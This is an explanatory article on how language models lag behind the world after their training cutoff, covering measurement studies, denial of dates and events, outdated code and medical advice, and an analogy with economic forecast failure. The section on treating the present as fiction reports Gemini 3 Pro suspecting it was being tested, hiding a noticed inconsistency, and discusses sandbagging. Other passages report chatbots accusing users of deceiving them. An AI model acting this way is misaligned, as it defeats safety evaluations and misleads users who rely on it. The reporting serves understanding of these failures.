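# How language models should reason about a world that changed after their training cutoff

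## What is a training cutoff, and how far behind the present is a deployed model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. The collection stops at a date called the training cutoff, which developers often call the knowledge cutoff. People then use the model for months or years while governments and products change, so an answer that was right at the cutoff may have become wrong. Economists face a similar problem when they fit models to past data and use them in a world that may have changed since. They have spent decades studying why the forecasts fail and how to limit the damage, but few researchers have yet tried their remedies on language models.

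Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the developer's software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until the model predicts the collected text well. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and usually goes on to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. After that the weights stay as they are. If θ stands for the weights and x for the input, the model computes

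p(next piece of text | x, θ)

and the calendar appears nowhere in that expression. The same question, sent in September 2026 and again in September 2027, yields the same probabilities. A model has the date only if the date stands in its input, typically because the developer has written it into the system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message), or if something else in the input allows an inference.

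### One model, several dates

A single model can have more than one cutoff date. On a help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the American company Anthropic states that it trained its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025, which is the model's stated cutoff. A comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's product page for a later model, gives February 2025 for Haiku 4.5. The two pages do not conflict, because the table lists the "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". By Anthropic's own estimate, then, the model's knowledge of the last five months covered by its training data is patchier than its knowledge of the months before.

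Both of those dates are declared for the model as a whole. The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge of one subject is current, and it has to be measured. A model may be up to date on football and two years behind on tax law, so its effective cutoff can differ from one subject to another.

The release date comes later still. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a survey of developers' documentation. Anthropic still listed the model in its line-up in September 2026, when a user would have been 14 months past the stated cutoff and 19 months past the reliable one. This interval between the cutoff and use, called the time since cutoff, is what matters for the user, and it is the only one of these figures that keeps growing.

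### Old pages in new crawls

The term "effective cutoff" goes back to Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who also devised a way to measure it. They used perplexity, a standard gauge of how much a text surprises a model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )

so a perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data scores low.

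Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of each month's values, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model best matches the versions from that month. The minimum is often shallow, so they advise treating it as a range of dates.

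Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and, as expected, their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. RedPajamas' training data contained a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

The training data of these models is public, so the researchers could search it for the cause. They looked for documents resembling the Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the closest monthly version. In the RedPajamas data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text predated 2023. Most of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that nearly all developers of open models use. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawl from 2023 contains versions going back to 2016. The developers of FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's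 own site, but their model still showed an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, because copies on other sites remained in the data.

Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Deduplication can also do harm by moving a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile, on which Pythia was trained, deliberately includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia with a version trained on deduplicated data, the second version lacked the sharp minimum at March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to a controlled experiment, and it suggests that the proportion of old to new text matters more than the date of the newest document.

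The method requires access to a model's probabilities, which commercial developers often withhold. The researchers tested some closed models, but they could not check those results against the training data, Marone said in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a post by Ai2, the institute behind one of the open models in the study. A model can also be familiar with an old version of an article without giving outdated answers, and the models tested are old by now.

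Another reason for the lag is that people keep writing about events for years after they happen. An event in March produces news reports that month, but analyses, court rulings, encyclopedia revisions and passing mentions in other articles follow over the next several years. A collection that ends in April includes only the first reports. Cheng and colleagues did not measure this effect, but it follows from how text accumulates, and it would leave the final months before any cutoff thinly covered even if crawls contained no stale copies.

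### Testing models on dated news

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used models' answers instead of their probabilities, so they could test commercial models as well. They sampled roughly 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then hand-picked the 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have known before the news broke, about seven for each week. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model had to answer briefly or write that it did not know. A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

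The scores, in order of date, form a time series, and a training cutoff should appear in it as a sudden drop. To find such drops the researchers used PELT, an algorithm for detecting changepoints. It divides the series into segments so as to minimise

Σ cost(segment) + β × (number of changepoints)

where the cost measures how far the scores in a segment scatter around a common level, and the penalty β prevents the algorithm from inserting a break at every wobble. Statisticians use the same tool to find structural breaks, lasting changes in the process that generates the data.

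Pęzik and colleagues report results for 35 models. Twelve had a single changepoint, 22 had two or more, and one scored too low throughout to have any. xAI's Grok-4 comes close to having a single, clean cutoff. Its average stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then collapsed, consistent with xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined in steps, averaging 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but doesn't reflect the first.

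The researchers suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect stages of training, for example a first round of pre-training on data up to early 2023 and a smaller update later. That is plausible for any one model, but in eleven models from nine companies, the first changepoint falls on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and rival firms are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight. A change in the questions around that time, or in the web content available to everyone's crawlers, would better explain the coincidence. However, Grok-4 shows no break there, which counts against the questions simply having become harder. The method may also affect the pattern, because PELT fits flat segments and so turns a gradual decline, such as thin recent coverage would produce, into a series of steps. The partial cutoffs are therefore good evidence that knowledge fades before the stated date,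 but weaker evidence about why.

A model's score may also drop after a certain date because post-training taught it to decline questions about later events, even if pre-training covered them. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last changepoint, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and answered the rest, mostly incorrectly.

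The dates for GPT-OSS-120B also differ widely. OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024, the drop on the benchmark comes at September 2023, and the model answered September 2021 when asked. In the study, the cutoffs that models reported were never later than the declared ones. Of the 23 models whose developers declare a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date and six gave the same one. Users can draw the wrong conclusion from an early date. In a forum post, *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a customer who had selected GPT-5.5 and received the answer "June 2024" suspected OpenAI of secretly substituting an older model, but an ordinary wrong self-report would explain the answer equally well. Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from verb tense, by finding the date at which a model stops describing events in the past tense.

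### Release lags in 2026

The table below lists four models from 2026. The cutoffs come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the Fable 5.1 page, and two model cards (short technical descriptions that developers publish with a model), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). The release dates also come from the developers; those for the Gemini models are in Google's release notes. The lag runs from the month of the cutoff to the month of release.

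| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 in some domains) | 13 August 2026 | 5 months (19 months) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 3 months |

So three to five months is typical of this small group, going by the headline dates. But those dates can overstate how recent a model's knowledge is. Google DeepMind warns that in some domains the knowledge of Gemini 3.7 Flash may be "limited to January 2025", as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family, but does not name the domains. For earlier models, outside researchers had to infer much the same thing. Anthropic gives identical reliable and training cutoffs for both Fable models, whereas those for Haiku 4.5 were five months apart. That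 may mean the company has solved the problem of thin recent data, but the *LLMLagBench* results of 2025 predate these models and cannot confirm it.

A new model does not always have a later training cutoff than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for Fable 5.2 and the earlier Fable 5.1. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, but *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* puts its cutoff at January 2025, 16 months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Flash's model card for information about the training data.

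A model's lag is smallest at release and grows for as long as the model stays in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so by early December the model was seven months behind. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when any software still using it will be 15 months past the model's cutoff. Sometimes the cutoff changes without the user doing anything. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

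### Three questions for a model in use

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks Claude Fable 5, running without web search, which Claude model is the newest. The model needs the current date, which the system prompt can supply. Otherwise, the model has to estimate it.

From the current date, the model can work out only that eleven months have passed since January. It still has to judge that AI products are likely to have changed a lot in that time, while the boiling point of water has not. In this case, Anthropic has released Fable 5 itself, then 5.1 and 5.2, all after the training data ended.

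When asked about the latest model, a language model could name the most recent one in its training data as though nothing had happened since, name it and say how old the information is, or tell the user to look it up. Knowing the correct date doesn't settle which answer to give. The exact date isn't necessary either, because a rough idea that many months have passed is enough to recognize that the first answer is a bad one.

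## What goes wrong when a model takes its cutoff for the present?

The best-known failures are arguments with users about the date. In February 2023 a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened two months earlier. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, and told the user to apologize. Users can easily catch a mistake like that because they know what year it is. But a model can also recommend a treatment that has since been replaced, or an unsafe version of a program, in the same tone as everything else it writes, giving the user no reason to check.

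### Denying the date

Nearly three years later, a much more capable model made the same mistake with an expert. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report, the model accused him of deceiving it when he told it the date. As proof he gave it news stories, pictures and the results of a Google search, but the model dismissed them all as AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the pictures. Karpathy eventually noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. With search on, the model wrote that its "internal clock was wrong" and confirmed the headlines he had already given it, such as the delay of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

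The headlines were the same when the user supplied them and when a tool later did, so the model's response must have changed because of their source, not their content. Some distrust of users is sensible because people do try to fool chatbots, but this claim about the date should have needed very little proof. Models are usually released some time after their training cutoff, so a model should expect the date to be later than anything it has read about, even if its training data suggests otherwise. This is Karpathy's own account of one conversation, so it doesn't show how often Gemini 3 behaved this way.

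A wrong date can also cause harm when the model doesn't argue with the user about it. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes converting a website to another format with Google's coding tool Antigravity. The model offered to add references for the user's statements about a war, and every link the user checked led to an error page. The model then explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. That explanation may be true, but it is weak evidence that the wrong date caused the bad links, because models also invent links on older subjects and can just as easily invent a reason afterwards.

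### Denying an event

A model can have the right date and still deny recent events. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes the replies several chatbots gave when Brian Barrett, executive editor of *Wired*, asked about the capture. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

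ChatGPT had apparently not searched the web, which left it with its training data, and training data can't settle whether a later event happened. Let E be the event and N the absence of any record of it in the training data. If E falls after the cutoff,

P(N | E) = P(N | not E) = 1

so by Bayes' rule N leaves the probability of E exactly where it was. Captures of presidents are rare, and a model may fairly start from a low probability. A low probability still only justifies an answer like "I have no information about this", not a flat denial. Perplexity's reply has a different flaw. The phrase "late 2025" suggests that it drew on fairly recent pages, just not on that morning's, so a gap of days or weeks can be enough.

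Both replies also blamed the user. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a true report may come away thinking it was a hoax, which is worse than getting no answer. In brief tests a couple of hours later, Marcus found that ChatGPT no longer made the error and inferred that OpenAI had patched it. But ChatGPT may have searched the web by then, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. By 5 January, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions about the capture, and most of the chatbots answered accurately.

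### Treating the present as fiction or a test

A model can answer correctly even when its reasoning treats real news as possibly fake. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, collects excerpts from the visible reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before answering, with search switched on. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but it had written in its reasoning that the news pages it found suggested "alternate reality or satire". The model also classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as hypothetical. When the blogger asked about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, the model reasoned that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it.

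In that last case the input gave the current date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as more evidence that it was being tested. A date and fresh search results are the two obvious remedies, and the model had both but treated them as part of the test. The blogger adds that Gemini "nearly always" reached a reasonable answer in the end, and complains mainly about the time and computation it wasted.

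The doubts matter more for safety. Before a release, developers place a model in staged situations to see whether it will deceive people or sabotage work. A model that recognizes the staging might behave well only during the test, or deliberately underperform to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either way, the results would not predict its behavior in real use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes several transcripts in which the model recognized an artificial environment. In one, the model had read that it was 6 a.m., but an email it had just sent was stamped 8 a.m. It attributed the mismatch to a "simulation artifact" and continued without mentioning it. In another, from training, it faced a situation that seemed contradictory or impossible and wrote, "My trust in reality is fading." Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging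 and found none.

The environments in those transcripts were artificial, so the suspicion was correct, but an outdated sense of the present also creates false alarms. If ordinary news from 2026 looks staged, a model can't use oddness to distinguish a test from real work, and researchers who read "this is a test" in its reasoning can't assume that it has detected anything. The worry is that an agent, a model that acts through software tools, will delete real files or send real emails because it assumes nothing is at stake. Constantly suspecting a test doesn't guarantee good behavior, as one reader of the blog post joked it would. The model would have to behave better under test, and it might equally dismiss a real warning as part of the scenario.

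Nobody in these accounts observed such an accident. The blogger chose striking examples from a model they already found odd, and didn't count how often these occurred or put the same questions to other models. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced its answer. The excerpts show that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes interpreted real news as fiction, but not that this changed its behavior.

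### Outdated code that still runs

Programmers usually rely on libraries of ready-made code. Library maintainers keep adding functions, changing the inputs that existing functions accept, and deprecating old ones, which means advising against their use and often removing them later. Google's documentation warns that coding agents often suggest deprecated Gemini 1.5 models and an older toolkit for connecting to Gemini. Microsoft (2026) attributes this to the balance of the training data. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials, forum answers and public code behind it, while its replacement has six months.

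A model's own name is usually too new for its training data. Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* says that the company's models "don't know about themselves when they're trained". When a user of the code editor Cursor selected Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system prompt gave the model's name, but the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew of no such Anthropic model and listed only older ones. The user's post, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, takes this as a sign that Cursor was serving a different model, much as the GPT-5.5 customer had suspected of OpenAI. In a programming task, the same gap can lead an assistant to "correct" a valid new model name to an old one.

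Up-to-date instructions can greatly improve a model's success at coding tasks. Google wrote instructions and sample code for its Gemini API, then tested its models on 117 coding tasks with and without them. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 28.2% to 96.6%. The model could evidently do the work and lacked only current information. The tasks involved a product that had recently changed a lot, so 28.2% is a poor measure of the model's general programming ability.

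*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls generated by GPT-3.5, a model now long obsolete, were deprecated. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen newer models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. They separated stable functions, which were identical in every version, from evolving ones, which the maintainers had added, changed or removed. Without tools, the models had to complete missing calls in real code, name functions from descriptions, and recall their parameters. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. The gap between stable and evolving functions was small for old versions of the libraries and widest for the most recent.

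Cipollone and colleagues found that giving models a description of the function they needed, with its name blanked out, raised their accuracy at completing calls by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library version the code had to work with did not raise it further. The models changed some answers when given the version number, but they had not learned which form of a function belonged to which version. A date in the system prompt might fail for the same reason, although the study did not test dates. It also found that nearness to the training cutoff did not explain the weaker scores on recent versions. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from training data that mixes old and new code, which a later cutoff alone would not fix.

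Documentation doesn't always work as well as it did for Google. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them small and now old, by giving them information about 270 library changes made after December 2023. With only a short note on the change, the models used the new function about 75% of the time, and 42.55% of the resulting programs ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%.

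### Old versions with known security holes

Code that runs correctly can still be unsafe if it installs a vulnerable version of a library, and users seldom check which version a model has chosen. For *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each library. GPT-5.4's median choice was about 16 months older than its August 2025 cutoff. Across the ten models, the lag ranged from 9 to 31 months, though six of the cutoffs were reported by the models themselves, which is unreliable.

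Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks included at least one library version with a publicly recorded vulnerability. Between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff, so the training data could have included the warnings along with the old version numbers. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version numbers from an outside source substantially reduced exposure to vulnerabilities.

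The headline rates overstate what outdated memory contributes. Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and where a model gave no version they filled in the latest release, which can also be vulnerable. When the prompt asked for versions beside each library, GPT-5.4 supplied 95% of them, and 46.2% of tasks had a vulnerability. When the prompt asked for a separate requirements file, GPT-5.4 supplied only 6%, so nearly all the versions were the latest releases the researchers had filled in, and 28.1% of tasks had a vulnerability. The difference of about 18 percentage points is a rough but better estimate of the harm from old version numbers, though the two prompts did not produce exactly the same libraries.

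### Outdated medical advice

In medicine it is easier to tell an outdated answer from one that was never right, because professional societies publish dated guidelines and later replace them. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used these guidelines to build a test called TempoMed-Bench. They gathered guideline papers from a public medical archive and used language models to find 721 differences between newer guidelines and older ones by the same organization on the same topic. A language model then turned each difference into a multiple-choice question that named the year of the newer guideline. The options were the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible recommendations found in neither guideline, and "I don't know". The researchers gave each model every question with the options in three different orders.

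| Model | Newer guideline | Older guideline | Neither guideline | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 8.89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 8.98% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 9.12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.59% | 0.18% |

When GPT-5 picked a wrong recommendation, it picked the older guideline's five times as often as the other two wrong options combined, so its mistakes came mostly from recalling outdated guidance rather than guessing at random. GPT-4o gave half as many outdated answers, but largely because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. Of the recommendations it did pick, 14% were outdated, compared with 17% for GPT-5. Declining so often also removed many correct answers.

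The newer guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, and many were available when OpenAI trained GPT-5, so its 15% is not an error rate for changes after its cutoff. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training data, which fits other tests that found thin coverage of recent months.

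The models were also poor at identifying which recommendation was current in a given year. In a smaller experiment, the researchers named a year between 2000 and 2026 and asked whether the latest guideline in that year supported a given statement. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the change. GPT-5's answers did so in fewer than 4% of cases, and in 78% they followed no coherent pattern from year to year.

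Retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input, did not reliably help when Guan and colleagues tested two systems that search the medical literature. GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools, a higher baseline than in the table. ToolUniverse raised its score to 85.3%, while Biomni lowered it to 76.55%. GPT-4.1's score changed by little more than a point with either system. With 721 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so only the rise to 85.3% stands out clearly. In one failure that the researchers examined, the search found the correct guideline but also returned other pages that may have conflicted with it, and the model still answered wrongly.

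### Which errors do the most harm?

No one has compared these errors by the damage they cause, and the studies counted risky answers, not injuries or break-ins. Still, the harm from an error depends on how often it happens, how likely people are to miss it, and what happens if they do. A wrong year is easy to notice. A model's doubts about reality are less visible because most users never open the reasoning, but in the published excerpts these doubts rarely spoiled the answer. A false denial of breaking news can mislead people who are trying to check a rumor, although the danger shrinks once the news is widely reported.

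Outdated recommendations probably do the most harm. People ask about a drug or a library because they don't know the current answer, and an old answer looks plausible because it used to be right. A model can also give many people the same outdated answer. In Wang and colleagues' study, 75% of the version numbers that models gave for requests, a widely used Python library, were 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability.

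Access to search offers limited protection here, because an agent typically looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. Cipollone and colleagues found that models often fell back on familiar functions that exist in nearly every version of a library. Such code can run without an error even when the function is the wrong one, so, in their words, it "gives retrieval nothing to act on".

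## Why do forecasts fail after the world changes?

Outdated answers are wrong in a consistent direction, so they don't cancel out over many questions as random errors would. A model that recommends an outdated drug today will recommend it again tomorrow. Economic forecasters know this pattern well. In Britain, they failed to foresee the high inflation and weak growth of the 1970s, the surge in consumer spending in the mid-1980s, and the severity of the early 1990s recession. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, count these episodes as forecast failure, which means that forecasts are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's past fit or earlier record. A model of a very volatile series may miss badly every month without failing in this sense, because it is as accurate as it ever was.

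The two economists spent years working out which changes make forecasts fail, and concluded that changes in averages cause most of the damage.

### A wrong model in a stable world

According to *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016), traditional forecasting theory assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays much the same over the forecast period. If both assumptions hold, forecasters should use whichever model best fits the past, and forecast failure should be rare. Clements and Hendry assume instead that every model is a simplification, wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and occasionally shift abruptly. Three American economists warned of such changes in October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, writing that the relations of 1935–39 "may not exist at all today".

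When forecasts fail, people naturally suspect the model first. Castle and colleagues use a simple regression to show why that is usually a mistake. Suppose that some quantity y depends on several others, z₁ to z_N:

y(t) = θ + Σ βᵢ × (zᵢ(t−1) − κᵢ) + noise

Here κᵢ is the average of zᵢ, so every bracket averages zero and θ is the average of y. Each slope βᵢ gives the response of y when zᵢ is above or below its average. If a forecaster knows about only some of the z's and leaves out the rest, her forecasts miss part of the movement in y and are less accurate than they could be. But the omitted terms average zero, so her errors do too, and her errors were just as large in the data she used to fit the model. Her forecasts have not failed, because they are no worse than the model's record.

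Next, give her the perfect model, with every variable and every coefficient correct, and let the average of y move from θ to θ*. Her forecasts are now wrong by θ* − θ on average, and they stay wrong until she changes her value for θ. This is a location shift. If the slopes change instead, while θ and the averages of the inputs stay where they were, the brackets still average zero. Her errors get larger, but they don't lean to one side. (Castle and colleagues let the inputs' averages move as well, but then the result holds only if the forecaster measures the inputs from their new averages.)

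Clements and Hendry reject several other explanations on similar grounds. Imprecise estimates, overlapping variables and overfitting (mistaking accidents in the data for lasting patterns) all make forecasts worse, but mostly to a degree that already shows in the model's past fit. They become dangerous mainly in combination with a shift. For example, if a model includes an irrelevant variable and that variable then jumps, the forecasts jump too, even though the outcome doesn't change. The argument also implies that if failure comes from a later shift, no test of the model on earlier data can reveal it in advance.

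### A worked example

Let each period's value depend on the one before:

y(t) = 1 + 0.5 × y(t−1) + noise

The long-run average m satisfies m = 1 + 0.5m, so m = 2. Suppose the forecaster knows this equation exactly. Then the world changes, raising the constant from 1 to 2.5 and the long-run average to 5, but the forecaster keeps using the old equation.

Once the series has settled at its new level, the latest value is typically 5, and the old model forecasts 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. The outcome averages 5, so the forecast is 1.5 too low on average. This error recurs every period, even though the forecaster always has the latest data, because the data move the forecast only halfway from the old average to the new one. Forecasts during the transition are also 1.5 too low on average. If the series starts from 2, it averages 3.5, 4.25 and 4.625 in the first three periods after the shift, while the model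 forecasts 2, 2.75 and 3.125.

A change in the equation does not always have this effect. The table shows how well the old model forecasts four versions of the process, each of which has settled and has noise of variance 1. The mean squared error is the average of the squared forecast errors, so it reflects both bias and scatter.

| True process | Its average | Old model's average error | Mean squared error |
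|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5 × previous value (no change) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 + 0.8 × previous value | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2.5 + 0.5 × previous value | 5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 1 + 0.8 × previous value | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the second and fourth rows. In the second, the constant falls just enough to keep the average at 2, and the old model's forecasts become only somewhat noisier. In the fourth, the constant stays at 1, so the steeper slope raises the average to 5, and the old model fails as badly as it did when the constant changed. If the average moves, it matters little which coefficient changed. For this reason, Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, separate location shifts from what they call stochastic breaks, such as a change in a slope, which may or may not bias the forecasts.

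Clements and Hendry simulated two linked variables and changed every constant and slope by between 30 and 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, but kept the averages fixed. On a graph, the result looks almost identical to a run with no change. When they moved only the averages, by three standard deviations, the jump was obvious. Changes that leave the averages fixed can therefore go unnoticed for years. In a simulation in Hendry's *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000), three of four slopes changed sign, and a standard test for breaks still caught the change less than a quarter of the time. These simulations confirm the algebra, but they don't show how often each kind of shift happens in real economies. The economists use the record of real forecasts to judge that.

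### Shifts, outliers and bad data

A single surprising observation doesn't prove that anything lasting has happened. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon distinguish three reasons an outcome may surprise a forecaster. Intrinsic unpredictability is ordinary noise. Instance unpredictability comes from rare, extreme draws, popularly known as black swans, from a distribution that has not changed. Extrinsic unpredictability occurs when the distribution itself changes without warning.

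The next few observations are usually enough to tell an extreme draw from a location shift. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value at least ten standard deviations from the average is at most 1 in 100, so the probability of two independent values like that in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. After a location shift, values keep landing near the new average, and each one looks extreme under the old distribution.

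With only one new observation, a forecaster can't tell a shift from an error in the data. Statistical offices revise their first estimates, sometimes heavily, and a wrong figure for the latest quarter affects the forecast much as a real shift would. Castle and colleagues add that the forecaster should move toward the new figure if it is real and ignore it if it is a mistake. A wrong guess therefore makes the forecast worse than doing nothing.

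### The pull of the old average

The reason that the old model never catches up is easier to see after subtracting the previous value from both sides of the equation:

y(t) − y(t−1) = −0.5 × (y(t−1) − 2) + noise

In this form, the model predicts that half of any gap between the latest value and 2 will close in the next period. This rule works well as long as the series returns to 2. After the shift, the latest value is 5, the gap is 3, and the model predicts a fall of 1.5. The fall doesn't happen, so the gap remains and the model predicts the same fall again the next period.

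Economists used to call equations of this type error-correction models. Clements and Hendry prefer "equilibrium correction", because such a model corrects toward its built-in equilibrium and does not correct its own errors. The class is very large and includes ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (systems in which each of several variables depends on the recent past of all of them) and the large theoretical models that many central banks use.

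Forecasts made further ahead are worse. In the example, the average error h periods ahead is

(1 − 0.5^h) × (5 − 2)

which is 1.5 one period ahead, 2.25 two periods ahead, and close to 3 after several more. At long horizons the latest data no longer affect the forecast, and the old model simply gives its old average of 2.

In 1984 new legislation led British banks to pay interest on ordinary current accounts, so people had much less reason to keep their money elsewhere. M1, the narrow measure of money that includes these accounts, began to grow faster than ever before. Clements and Hendry show forecasts for 1985 to 1989 from a model whose equation for M1 had held steady for almost a decade. Quarter after quarter, the model predicted that M1, adjusted for inflation, would fall. Nearly all the outcomes lay outside its 95% forecast intervals. The legislation was public knowledge, but the model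 could not reflect it because it had no variable for the interest paid on current accounts, which had been zero until then.

Some models still forecast well after an upheaval. Castle and colleagues fitted standard models to British data up to 2007 and forecast annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from 2008 to mid-2011. Even with the latest figures each time, a model based on past growth alone overestimated growth by 1.1 percentage points on average. Over roughly the same period, their standard models forecast unemployment with average errors of 0.2 points or less. GDP fell by about 6%, which in the past would have meant a large rise in unemployment, but the rate rose only from 5.5% to 8%. The unemployment models used a relation between unemployment and the gap between the real interest rate and economic growth. That relation had lasted some 150 years, and it held again when the Bank of England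 cut its rate to 0.5%. A model that used GDP growth instead did far worse. Even in this severe recession, whether a model failed depended on which relation it used. This is a single episode, and the researchers note that unemployment shifted in the 1940s and late 1970s.

### Expectations formed before a shift

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently rational forecaster would escape the problem. Much of economics assumes that people form the best possible expectation from the information they have, and a textbook argument seems to guarantee that such expectations are right on average. It defines next period's value as its expected value plus a surprise:

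y(t+1) = E[y(t+1) | information at t] + surprise

Taking expectations of both sides, given the same information, makes the average surprise zero.

Hendry and Mizon point out that the argument doesn't specify the date of the probability distribution. An expectation is an average over a distribution, and the only one available at time t is the one that holds at time t. The surprise averages zero under that distribution, but if the distribution moves before t+1, the surprise averages the shift in the mean. In the worked example, someone who expects 2 just before the shift has reasoned correctly, but the next value will still average 3.5. VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, an article for general readers, gives the example of a fair coin that someone swaps overnight for one that lands heads 60% of the time, which makes today's correct expectation of 50% wrong for tomorrow's toss.

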